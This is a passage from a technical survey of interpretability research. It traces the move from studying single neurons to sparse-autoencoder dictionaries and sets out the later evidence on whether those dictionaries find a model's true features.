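**Sufficiency** means that changing the neuron is enough to change the behaviour. Showing this requires intervening on the neuron, making the same intervention on comparable neurons as a control, and checking everything else the model does. Fixing the sentiment unit at 1 meets the basic definition, although the model would not normally hold a unit at the end of its range for a whole review. The edits to BERT's knowledge neurons were sufficient about a third of the time.

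Measuring damage to other behaviour can mislead on its own. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) compared several ways of finding neurons for facts in models that process images and text. The neurons that did the least damage to other knowledge when suppressed were also less effective at suppressing the target. Neurons that do very little will always look precise, so a researcher needs to report both the effect on the target and the damage to other knowledge. The wording of the test also matters, because an edit that works for "toothache" but not for "tooth pain" changes only how the model responds to a phrase.

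**Necessity** means that the model fails without the neuron, and it is what most people imagine when they hear of a neuron for a fact. A lower probability for the right answer is not enough to show it. None of the neurons discussed here has clearly met this standard. The sentiment classifier did about as well without the sentiment unit, BERT made nearly all its grammatical choices correctly without its number neurons, and Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to produce a wrong answer. Even a wrong answer doesn't prove that the information is gone. In Shone and Dunlap's follow-up work on "unlearning" (training a model to forget something), most of the methods they tested appeared to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

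### Which failures superposition explains

A concept can survive the loss of a neuron under either superposition or redundancy, but the side effects would differ. In the earlier layer, 512 neurons represent 4,096 features, and each feature has a different pair of neurons. Switching off one neuron halves the reading of the target feature and of the 15 other features on that neuron, which would be unrelated to the target. Switching off both neurons of the pair removes the target's reading and halves the readings of 30 other features.

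Suppose a layer without superposition has two clean copies of one feature, either of which is enough for later layers. Switching off one copy changes nothing, and switching off both removes only that feature. So if the target survives when neurons are switched off, it is probably redundant or spread thinly over many neurons. If something unrelated breaks, superposition is a possible cause.

By this test, the evidence so far shows a lot of redundancy and little clear superposition. Donnelly and Roegiest's result is consistent with extra copies of the sentiment signal, or with a signal spread weakly over many units. BERT's plural neuron has a side effect on "scattered", but that word usually accompanies plurals. Erasing work locations raised the perplexity of BERT's other relations by 10.1 per cent. This might be because the neurons involved have unrelated functions, or because they respond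 to places in general, which birthplaces and citizenship also involve.

Both facts that broke depend on the one thing the John neuron adds, so counting broken facts alone would wrongly suggest superposition. Damage to several behaviours is good evidence of superposition only if those behaviours don't depend on the same output.

Researchers noticed all of these neurons because they matched something the researchers were looking for or could easily name, and such neurons are the least likely to serve several unrelated functions. A search that starts from sentiment, capitals or plurals will tend to miss features that a model represents in neurons that match no particular concept.

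## From neurons to sparse dictionaries, 2022–2023

In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021), Yun, Chen and colleagues argued that probes can reveal only the structures researchers already expect. They instead used an algorithm to find directions in a model's activations, then interpreted each direction. In September 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition* gave researchers a new reason to do this, and by the end of 2023 much of the field had moved from labelling neurons to labelling the entries of learned dictionaries.

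### A dictionary for BERT

Researchers had already split word embeddings into sparse sums of directions. In one example, the vector for "apple" was 0.09 of a "dessert" direction, 0.11 of "organism", 0.16 of "fruit", 0.22 of "mobile & IT" and 0.42 of other things. Yun and colleagues assumed that the vectors inside a transformer have the same form. They used sparse coding with non-negative coefficients to learn one dictionary for the outputs of all the layers of a 12-layer BERT. They chose a single dictionary because each layer adds to the output of the earlier layers.

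To interpret a direction, Yun and colleagues looked at the 1,000 words on which it was strongest. For one direction that responded to the word "left", the top examples in the earliest layer mixed several senses, but by layer 4 they all used it as a verb, as in "he left the house". A classifier that used only this direction's strength could tell the verb from other uses with an F1 of 96.5 per cent, compared with 96.3 for a BERT model fine-tuned to tag parts of speech. The comparison was uneven, since the tagger has to handle every word and they had picked this direction because it responded to "left". Other directions were harder to predict, such as one for unit conversions like "56 inches (140 cm)".

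Yun and colleagues describe such dictionaries as typically overcomplete, but Bricken and colleagues later called this one undercomplete, with fewer directions than dimensions. The results therefore show that sparse directions can be interpretable, but provide little evidence about whether a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

*Toy Models of Superposition*, which Anthropic published on 14 September 2022, made the size of the dictionary important, because if features outnumber dimensions, only an overcomplete dictionary can list them all. Bricken and colleagues recount that the paper offered three strategies: train models without superposition, learn an overcomplete dictionary from an ordinary model, or combine the two. Anthropic had tried something like the first in June 2022 with SoLU, an activation function meant to make neurons easier to interpret, and went on exploring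 all three. In *Interpretability Dreams* (24 May 2023), Olah wrote that his team was concentrating on superposition because its longer-term plans depended on solving it.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Classic sparse coding solves an optimisation problem for every input to find the strengths of the features. A sparse autoencoder gets them from a single, much cheaper calculation. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, an activation vector x goes through two steps:

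f = ReLU(E(x − m) + t)

x̂ = Df + m

The encoder first subtracts a fixed vector m, which training sets near the centre of the data. It then multiplies the result by the matrix E, which has one row per dictionary entry, and adds a constant t for each entry. The ReLU turns negative results into zero. The resulting vector f contains the strength of each entry. The entries are also called latents. The 2023 papers usually call them features, but "latent" does not imply that an entry matches anything the model itself represents.

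The decoder then rebuilds the activation. Each column of D is one latent's direction, with length 1, and x̂ is the sum of these directions weighted by the strengths in f, plus m. Training adjusts E, D, m and t to minimise the average over many tokens of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

This is the same objective as in sparse coding, with a squared reconstruction error and a penalty on the total strength.

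The three features at 120 degrees, with directions a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87) and c = (−0.5, −0.87), make a convenient test. Suppose an autoencoder has found them, so that the columns of D are a, b and c. Let the rows of E be the same three vectors, m and t be zero, and λ be 0.1.

| Step | Only A active | A and B active |
|---|---|---|
| Activation x | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) |
| Encoder output before the ReLU | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 |
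| Latents f | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Reconstruction x̂ | (1, 0) | (0.25, 0.43) |
| Squared error | 0 | 0.25 |
| Sparsity penalty | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Loss | 0.1 | 0.35 |

The autoencoder recovers a single active feature perfectly. When two are active, it identifies both but at half strength. More training can't fix this for every pair. The latent for A would have to equal 1 on A alone, A with B, and A with C. These inputs are the corners of a triangle, and a weighted sum plus a constant that equals 1 at all three corners equals 1 everywhere in the plane, so the latent would also fire on B alone. Sparse coding, which searches for the best strengths separately for each input, gets all these cases right.

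Bricken and colleagues tried several classic algorithms but deliberately chose a weaker method, an autoencoder, partly because it could learn from billions of examples. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features from the activations that the model itself can't access. An autoencoder's encoder works much like an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the model at reading overlapping features.

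The constants in t correct for positive interference, which doesn't occur in the triangle when only one feature is active. Suppose the directions of two features overlap by 0.2. When the first feature is active at strength 1, the second latent gets a reading of 0.2. Setting that latent's constant to −0.2 removes the false reading, but it also lowers every genuine reading by 0.2 unless the encoder's weights grow to compensate.

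### Choosing the sparsity penalty

As in sparse coding, the penalty favours a, b and c over other directions that rebuild the data equally well, but it also distorts the strengths.

With λ at 0.1 and only A active, reporting a strength of f gives a loss of (1 − f)² + 0.1f, which is lowest at f = 0.95. In general, the best report is λ/2 below the true strength, and a feature whose strength is below λ/2 is best reported as 0. With λ at 2, even A is best reported as 0. A larger λ thus gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. Some researchers noticed this systematic underestimation of feature strengths only after the founding papers had come out.

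Another common training failure is the dead latent, which never fires and so receives no gradient that could change it. Four times during training, Bricken and colleagues checked for latents that hadn't fired in the last 12,500 steps and reset each one to point toward an input that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly.

### A test with known answers

In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI safety company Conjecture showed that such a simple network could find the right directions. They published their results as *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*.

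They made artificial activations from random directions, twice as many as there were dimensions, with only a few active at a time. Some directions were active more often than others, and some tended to be active together. For each true direction, they measured its cosine similarity to the closest direction in the trained dictionary, then averaged the results. An average of 1 means every true direction is in the dictionary.

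Sharkey and his colleagues had thought the autoencoder might well reconstruct the data with the wrong directions. It did so when λ was too small, but it recovered nearly all the true directions over an almost tenfold range of λ. It still worked when the dictionary was eight times too large.

Nobody knows the true directions in a real model, so the team proposed three indirect checks on a dictionary's quality: whether latents start to die, whether the loss stays flat as λ changes, and whether dictionaries of different sizes learn similar directions. On the artificial data, these checks identified roughly the right settings. On the MLP activations of a small six-layer transformer, they were inconclusive. Latents didn't die even in the largest dictionaries, and dictionaries of different sizes often learned quite different directions.

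The report took the lack of dead latents as "very weak, tentative evidence" of more than 100,000 features in a model whose residual stream had 256 dimensions. Sharkey later regretted printing the number because he felt that many people had read too much into it. He also suspected that the autoencoders had needed more training. At the time, the team worried that if a model really has hundreds of features per dimension, training the autoencoders could cost more than training the model.

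According to Bricken and colleagues, other researchers soon replicated parts of this work and extended it to another six-layer model. Many of the same researchers then wrote the first of the two papers that established the method.

### Residual streams in Pythia

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* in September 2023, with Sharkey as supervisor. They mainly studied the residual streams of two Pythia models, which have 512 and 1,024 dimensions. As in the example above, the encoder and decoder shared weights. The main comparison used dictionaries with twice as many latents as the residual stream had dimensions.

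Cunningham and colleagues scored latents with the method that Bills and colleagues had used on GPT-2 XL, except that GPT-3.5 predicted the activations instead of GPT-4. They based each latent's score on ten passages, five that activated it strongly and five chosen at random. For comparison, they also scored the residual stream's coordinates, random directions, and the components that PCA and ICA found.

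In the early layers, the latents scored far higher than all the alternatives, but by layer 4 ICA did about as well, and in the last layer the latents were barely better than the rest. ICA was the strongest competitor throughout, even though it converged so slowly that the researchers ran it on only about 4 million activations. The absolute scores were modest. The first five latents in the layer 1 dictionary, whose order is arbitrary, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. Even the description of the highest-scoring one explains only about a third of the variance in its activations.

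A latent has a threshold and so fires rarely, while a PCA component is active on about half of all inputs, which alone could make it harder to describe. Cunningham and colleagues tested this by limiting PCA and ICA to the same number of active components per token as the autoencoder used. This closed only a small part of the gap.

The comparison provides limited evidence about neurons because the coordinates of the residual stream aren't neurons. In this experiment, those coordinates were also no more interpretable than random directions. The MLP layers do have neurons, and the results there were mixed. Many latents were more interpretable than the neurons, but many others never fired. In some dictionaries with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half of the latents were active enough to score, leaving fewer scorable latents than neurons.

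The interpretability result is also weak evidence for superposition. Dictionaries with fewer latents than dimensions got similar interpretability scores, so the readable descriptions didn't depend on having an overcomplete dictionary. The main advantage of the larger dictionaries was that they reconstructed the activations better.

To test whether the latents affected the model's behaviour, Cunningham and colleagues used sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob". They ran the model on a version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", recorded the latents, and copied some of their values into the run on the original sentence. Copying a few latents moved the output closer to that of the "Vanessa" version than copying the same number of PCA components did, and it changed the activations less. A dictionary trained without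 the sparsity penalty had no such advantage.

The dictionaries still lost a lot of information. Replacing the layer 2 activations of the smaller Pythia model with their reconstructions raised its perplexity on ordinary text from 25 to 40.

### Four thousand latents from 512 neurons

Bricken and colleagues published *Towards Monosemanticity* on 4 October 2023. They studied a much simpler model in far more detail, and they worked on the MLP neurons directly. Their transformer had one attention module and one MLP block with 512 ReLU neurons, and they trained it on 100 billion tokens. They then trained autoencoders on 8 billion of its MLP activation vectors, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 latents. Most of the analysis concerns one dictionary of 4,096 latents. Of these, 168 never fired in 100 million tokens and 292 fired less than once in a million, and the researchers left both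 groups out.

Their best-documented example is a latent for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up only 0.13 per cent of the training tokens, but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the latent is active and 98 per cent of those on which it is strongly active. Turning the latent off made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. The latent's activation had a correlation of 0.74 with a simple test for Arabic script. The correlation was not higher partly because other latents covered some of the cases this one missed, such as the prefix "al-".

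Inspecting individual neurons would not have revealed this feature. The researchers searched the 20 examples that most strongly activated each neuron and found only one piece of Arabic text. The neuron whose activations best matched the latent's responded to a mixture of non-English languages. The latent's direction had weights of at least 0.1 on 27 neurons, so it isn't a slightly cleaner version of one neuron.

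Bricken and colleagues had picked this latent because it was easy to test. To judge typical latents, co-author Adam Jermyn rated a random sample of latents and neurons without knowing which was which. For each unit, he looked at examples ranging from weak to strong activations and formed a hypothesis about what the unit represented. He then scored the unit out of 14, with up to 3 points for his confidence in the hypothesis, 5 for how well the activations fitted it, 3 for how well the tokens that the unit promoted fitted it, and 3 for how specific it was.

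The median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis about it, while the median latent scored 12. The sample was small, at 412 ratings of 162 latents and neurons, and the ratings relied on one person's judgement. Because the test samples evenly from weak and strong activations, it also tends to give lower scores to neurons that have one clear meaning when strongly active and a jumble of meanings when weakly active. Cammarata's 2026 audits of language models required only a main meaning, so they could pass neurons that would score low on this test.

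Automated ratings gave the same ranking. Claude, Anthropic's language model, predicted activations much better from descriptions of latents than from descriptions of neurons. It also guessed whether a unit would make a given token more likely, and was right 74 per cent of the time for latents and 58 per cent for neurons, where chance is 50 per cent. Bricken and colleagues didn't compare their latents with PCA or ICA components, so the evidence on those methods comes from the Pythia experiments.

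A control experiment tested whether readable latents might reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model has learned. The researchers shuffled the model's weights at random and trained an autoencoder on the result. Many of its latents fired on a single token, such as "file" or "nature", and most of the others made no sense. But the automated activation scores were higher for the shuffled model than for the real one, because a latent that always fires on the same token is easy to describe. Jermyn's ratings and the predictions about promoted tokens did favour the real model. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) later reported that standard measures of autoencoder quality were broadly similar for random and trained models. A high interpretability score is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found what a model learned, and the latents'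 effects on the model's output are more informative.

Bricken and colleagues also measured how much of the MLP layer their dictionary captured. When they replaced the layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, the model kept 79 per cent of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides. With a dictionary of 131,072 latents, it kept 94.5 per cent. They thought such figures overstated how much the dictionaries captured, because removing the MLP layer altogether is a very poor baseline and a model trained with a small MLP layer could reach similar percentages.

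### What a one-layer model cannot show

In a one-layer model, the MLP block's output goes almost straight to the model's output, so a latent's effect on the next token is roughly its activation times a fixed list of token scores. Bricken and colleagues chose a one-layer model partly because this made it easy to check what each latent does. In a deeper model, later layers process what a latent adds, so its effect could depend on the context.

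They also note that this nearly linear structure makes features more likely to be directions in the first place, so the results might not carry over to deeper models. The Pythia results partly reassured them. But a one-layer model has no chain of computation from one MLP block to the next, so experiments on it can't test whether latents are useful for tracing the steps of a calculation. They also can't establish how many latents a large model would need. The researchers also chose a small model because they expected it to have fewer features.

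Neel Nanda, who had seen early results, replicated the main finding on a different one-layer model. Only 4 per cent of his latents had directions that a single neuron could explain well, and another 4 per cent needed between two and ten neurons. The other 92 per cent were spread over many neurons, so if they are real features, someone studying neurons would have to combine dozens to see each one.

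He also found that more than half of his latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and that nearly all of these rare latents had the same encoder direction. On one input, 95 per cent of them fired together. The same direction appeared when he trained again from a different random start, but he couldn't interpret it. A dictionary can therefore have far fewer distinct features than entries.

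### An engineering problem

The main evidence for a true set of features, which any good dictionary would find, was agreement between models. Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer from a different random start and learned a dictionary for it. They then matched each latent in the first dictionary to the latent in the second whose activations correlated with it most strongly. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched neurons the same way. For the Arabic latent, the correlation was 0.91.

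Larger dictionaries also seemed to refine smaller ones instead of replacing them. A dictionary of 512 latents had one that responded to Base64 text, while a dictionary of 4,096 had three, one for letters, one for digits, and one for Base64 that encodes ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of features, and that smaller ones give a coarser summary of the same set. If so, the exact size of the dictionary wouldn't matter much. They took no official position on whether models are made of features or features are just a convenient description.

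Olah, the paper's corresponding author, and his co-authors concluded that much of the field's agenda now depended on "a difficult engineering and scaling problem", the kind that frontier AI companies know how to solve. They warned that for an MLP layer with 10,000 neurons, a dictionary 100 times as large would need an autoencoder with about 20 billion parameters. Many features might also be so rare that the autoencoder would have to be trained on a large part of the model's training data.

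Researchers hoped this work would lead to what Elhage and colleagues had called enumerative safety, which means checking a complete list of a model's features for anything dangerous, such as a capacity for deception. Cunningham and colleagues called this an "ambitious dream" and hoped their dictionaries were a step towards it. Researchers had once hoped for something similar from reading networks neuron by neuron.

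In May 2024, Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* extracted interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, though the dictionaries still lacked features for some concepts the model had clearly learned. The work showed that scaling the method from a one-layer model to a commercial one was technically feasible.

In the previous year's written debate *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one participant raised a different doubt. They counted the dictionary results as good news but still thought the field was far from useful, because its explanations accounted for so little of what models can do. Bricken and colleagues also worried about their own method that year, because they had no reliable measure of whether it was extracting good features. They described themselves as partly "wandering in the dark".

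Sharkey's doubts went further, though he expected sparse autoencoders to remain central to the field. Looking back at Conjecture's report after both papers had appeared, he wrote that autoencoders find separable directions in the activations, which may not be the ones the network uses. He thought the latents were probably too fine-grained, and pointed out that a list of them doesn't explain how they interact.

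Cunningham and colleagues had also looked for a natural stopping point as they varied the penalty. If a model's activations were sums of a definite set of features, one might expect the reconstruction error to jump once the penalty left too few latents active to cover them. The error rose smoothly instead, which they took as some evidence that there is no single correct way to decompose the activations.

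## Do sparse dictionaries find a true set of features?

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that good dictionaries all approximate one idealised set of features. Since 2024, researchers have tested this more directly by changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the random starting point of training, and checking whether the dictionary changes too.

"True features" can mean at least three things: the factors that generated the data, such as a text's language and topic; the units the network computes with, meaning the quantities its later layers use; or the description that best helps people predict and control the network. These can differ even in a layer that simply multiplies x and y by squaring their sum and their difference. Its data come from x and y, it computes with x + y and x − y, and the most useful description is probably "it outputs xy". A dictionary could therefore correctly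 identify the factors that generated the data but misidentify the units the network computes with.

### Training the same dictionary twice

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the output of the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only their random starting weights differed. The researchers then paired each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other, making the average similarity between paired directions as high as possible. They did this separately for encoder and decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if both pairings matched it to the same latent and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

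Two training runs shared only 42 per cent of their latents. With nine runs, about 35 per cent of a dictionary's latents still had no counterpart in any of the others. Dictionaries of 131,072 latents trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent of their latents.

A cosine of 0.7 is a fairly loose standard, since it allows two directions to be 46 degrees apart, so the latents that fail to meet it really do differ between runs. The shared latents reflect real agreement, because in 768 dimensions the best match for a given direction among 32,768 random ones would typically have a cosine of only about 0.15.

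Shared latents were easier to describe on average, but many unshared ones were also interpretable. One unshared latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 for how well it identified texts that activated the latent. The closest latent in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and fired on fragments of longer words.

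Perhaps the model has far more features than either dictionary can hold, and each run finds a different subset. Larger dictionaries should then overlap more, because each would cover more of the features. But Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell as the dictionaries grew, though it rose with longer training.

These results rule out treating one trained dictionary as the unique list of a network's features. Such a list could still exist, and training could fail to find it.

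To see which latents change between runs, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, again varying only the starting weights. For each latent in one dictionary, they calculated the fraction of the other 95 that contained a close match. About 52 per cent of the latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs. About 10 per cent were unstable and reappeared in at most 5 per cent. The average latent reappeared in 75 per cent of runs. That is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42 per cent, but the model and layer were different, the dictionaries were half the size, and a match required only similar decoder directions.

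Gerasimov and colleagues compared the effects of switching off stable and unstable latents, removing four unstable latents for every stable one because the unstable ones fired less often. Removing the stable latents still did much more damage, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. The unstable latents responded more often to fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation.

The unstable latents were also not random. They occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones and covered roughly the same region of activation space in every run, although their individual directions changed. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data containing 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features confined to a single plane. Nearly every run recovered the other 80 features, while latents in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. A few well-spaced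 directions are enough to cover a plane, and different runs learn different ones. Something similar might happen with the circle on which some models represent the days of the week. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for this explanation in real models is incomplete.

### Changing the size

If larger dictionaries only refined smaller ones, the choice of size would only set the level of detail. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is so, using eight dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small with between 768 and 98,304 latents. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no unit can be broken down into smaller ones.

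One way to test whether a dictionary is complete is to add latents from a larger dictionary to it, one at a time, and measure the reconstruction error. If the smaller dictionary already represents the same information, the addition counts it twice and the error rises. If the information is new, the error falls. In one such test, latents whose directions had a cosine below 0.7 with everything in the smaller dictionary tended to reduce the error. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the most similar latents in the smaller dictionary had cosines of only about 0.3. So the smaller dictionary missed some features altogether and represented others too coarsely.

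Larger dictionaries can also learn combinations of features instead of the individual features. Suppose every input is a coloured shape, with three possible colours and three possible shapes. Six latents can describe every input, but a dictionary with nine could have one for each combination, such as "blue square". If "blue" and "square" are at right angles and each has strength 1, two separate latents have a total strength of 2. A single latent along their sum reconstructs the input equally well with a strength of √2, about 1.41. The sparsity penalty is therefore lower for the nine combinations, even though six factors generated the data. The uniqueness theorems for sparse coding avoid this case by assuming that features occur in varied enough combinations.

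Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder, a "meta-SAE", on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system broke down into parts for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the matching latent out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance.

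However, the meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions. An Einstein latent would still partly decompose if it had a component of its own and also overlapped with "scientist". So the experiment is better evidence that latents share structure than that the network has no separate representation of Einstein.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete set of atomic features, though they studied only two models and no very large dictionaries.

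### A latent that skips the word "short"

Bricken and colleagues had already seen a Base64 latent split into three in a larger dictionary. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found similar cases in Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders from Google DeepMind. One dictionary had one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with an uppercase "L". Such splitting is fairly harmless, because someone who wants all the tokens starting with the letter can combine the two latents.

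Absorption is a worse problem. Chanin and colleagues studied it using the task of naming a word's first letter, where answers are easy to check. In a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, latent 6510 seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. But it didn't fire on "short", although the model could name that word's first letter and a linear probe could read it from the activations.

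Another latent, 1085, fired on "short" and its variants. Its direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent did on other words. Switching off latent 1085 hurt the model's ability to name the letter far more than switching off any other latent. When the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the latent's direction, switching it off had no significant effect.

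The sparsity penalty produces this result whenever one feature implies another. The word "short" always starts with S, so an autoencoder can store "short and starts with S" in one latent and leave the general "starts with S" latent inactive. This lowers the penalty for the same reason as in the "blue square" example. Chanin and colleagues showed this with four artificial features at right angles in 50 dimensions. The first was active on 25 per cent of inputs and each of the others on 5 per cent. When the features were independent, an autoencoder with four latents recovered them perfectly. When the second feature could occur only with the first, the latent for the first was inactive on inputs containing both, so it missed a fifth of the inputs it should have detected.

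This example had no superposition, and the dictionary had exactly the right number of latents. The autoencoder reached a lower loss than the true features would have given. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of training does not always find the factors that generated the data, even with enough data and a dictionary of the right size. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. They expect their measure to underestimate absorption, since it counts only cases where one latent takes over completely.

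The Gemma experiment is also some of the best evidence that a model has features of its own, which a dictionary can get wrong. The model seems to use the same "starts with S" direction for "short" as for other words beginning with S, but the dictionary splits that direction between latents. A supervised probe came closer to the unit the model computes with because the researchers knew what to look for.

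### Networks that have learned nothing

A dictionary can also yield convincing features when the network has learned none. Heap, Lawson and colleagues studied this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, first published in 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. The main dictionaries had 64 latents per dimension, with 32 active on each token.

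A language model wrote descriptions of 100 latents from each dictionary based on examples, then used each description to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the latent. The scores were similar for trained and random networks, especially in the larger models. In a control, the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same word had a different input each time it appeared. The scores then fell close to chance.

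Why might a random network have interpretable latents? If a layer's input is a sum of sparse features, x = Wf, then multiplying it by a random matrix A gives

Ax = (AW)f

The strengths in f stay the same and only the directions change, so a dictionary trained on Ax could recover factors that were already in the text, even though the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues found support for this in toy experiments. They also found signs that random networks make their inputs look sparser, and left open which effect matters more.

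One measure used by Heap and colleagues, how widely each latent's activations were spread across different tokens, did separate trained networks from random ones. The spread grew with depth in trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties, while most latents in random models stayed close to a single word, such as "trainers" or "papers". Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim that dictionaries miss what trained models learn, but, as with Bricken and colleagues' shuffled model, a high average score doesn't prove learned computation.

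Agreement between runs may be a better test. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable latents largely disappeared, even though the descriptions could still score highly. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that random weights pass on the structure of the text, because a fixed set of factors should reappear in every run. Either random networks blur these factors more than the toy experiments suggest, or the factors they preserve are too crowded for training to separate.

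### Dictionaries that hardly learn

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomised part of the dictionary instead. In one version, they fixed the decoder's directions at their random starting values and trained the rest. In another, they fixed the encoder. In a third, they trained the decoder's directions but kept each one's cosine with its starting value at 0.8 or more. Most of these dictionaries were for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and had 73,728 latents.

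The restricted dictionaries scored 0.87 for description quality, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and explained 79 per cent of the variance, compared with 85 per cent. They also came close to the fully trained ones on two tests of practical use. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that ordinary training might work similarly, reducing the error through small adjustments while the directions stay near their random starting points.

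That would explain why the result depends on the seed, but it can't be true of the stable latents in GPT-2, which converged on the same directions from 96 different starting points. Calling these dictionaries "random" also understates how much they learn. A direction of length 1 that has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value can still have a learned component of length 0.6 at right angles to that value, and with a fixed decoder the encoder can still learn when each latent should fire.

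Korznikov and colleagues' test on artificial data is harder to dismiss, because the true features were known. They generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some active much more often than others. Four kinds of autoencoder, all with the correct size and sparsity, each explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest latents on each input, recovered 43 per cent.

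The test was harder than Conjecture's 2022 experiment, which used only twice as many directions as dimensions, and probably harder than the problem in real layers. Compressed sensing requires a width proportional to k log(n/k), where k of the n features are active. That quantity is about 101 here, so even a decoder that knew all the directions would struggle to recover the features' strengths from 100 dimensions. In Gemma, with 160 of 73,728 latents active, it is about 980, well below the model's 2,304 dimensions. But crowding can't fully explain the results, because when all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them in the same 100 dimensions, while one of the other methods found 3 out of 3,200. For rare features, a good reconstruction is therefore very weak evidence that a dictionary has found them.

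### Making dictionaries agree

These results may be due to the training method, and there is some evidence for this. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several kinds of autoencoder, each with 16,384 latents, on the same layer of GPT-2.

| Autoencoder | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
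| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Hierarchical TopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity, and JumpReLU learns a separate firing threshold for each latent. In this comparison, the dictionaries that explained more variance were less stable. Paulo and Belrose also found that ReLU dictionaries, an older type, were more consistent across seeds. The unstable fraction of the TopK dictionary fell with more training but levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

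The trade-off may be avoidable. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several runs, removed near-duplicates, and started a new dictionary from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary dictionary and had far fewer unstable latents. Other researchers have tried tying each direction to typical data points or ordering the latents so that the first few must reconstruct most of the input. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) proposes a penalty on large autoencoder weights.

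Stability makes a latent a better candidate for a real feature, but it doesn't guarantee that the latent is one. In the "starts with S" example, the wrong dictionary has the lower loss, so every run could converge on it. PCA returns the same components every time on the same data, but those components can be mixtures of the real features.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as the same latent in two runs, since two directions with a high cosine may still affect the model differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore compares how removing each of two matched latents changes the output. This test comes closer to measuring what the network uses, because it compares the latents' effects as well as their directions. In DINOv2, an image model, the fraction of pairs that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

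Theoretical results also give reasons to expect agreement. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, two trained autoencoders that both rebuild the activations to within a small error must have nearly the same dictionaries and latent strengths. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that the features can be identified even when their number is unknown and exceeds the number of dimensions, as long as each input contains few of them and their directions are nearly at right angles.

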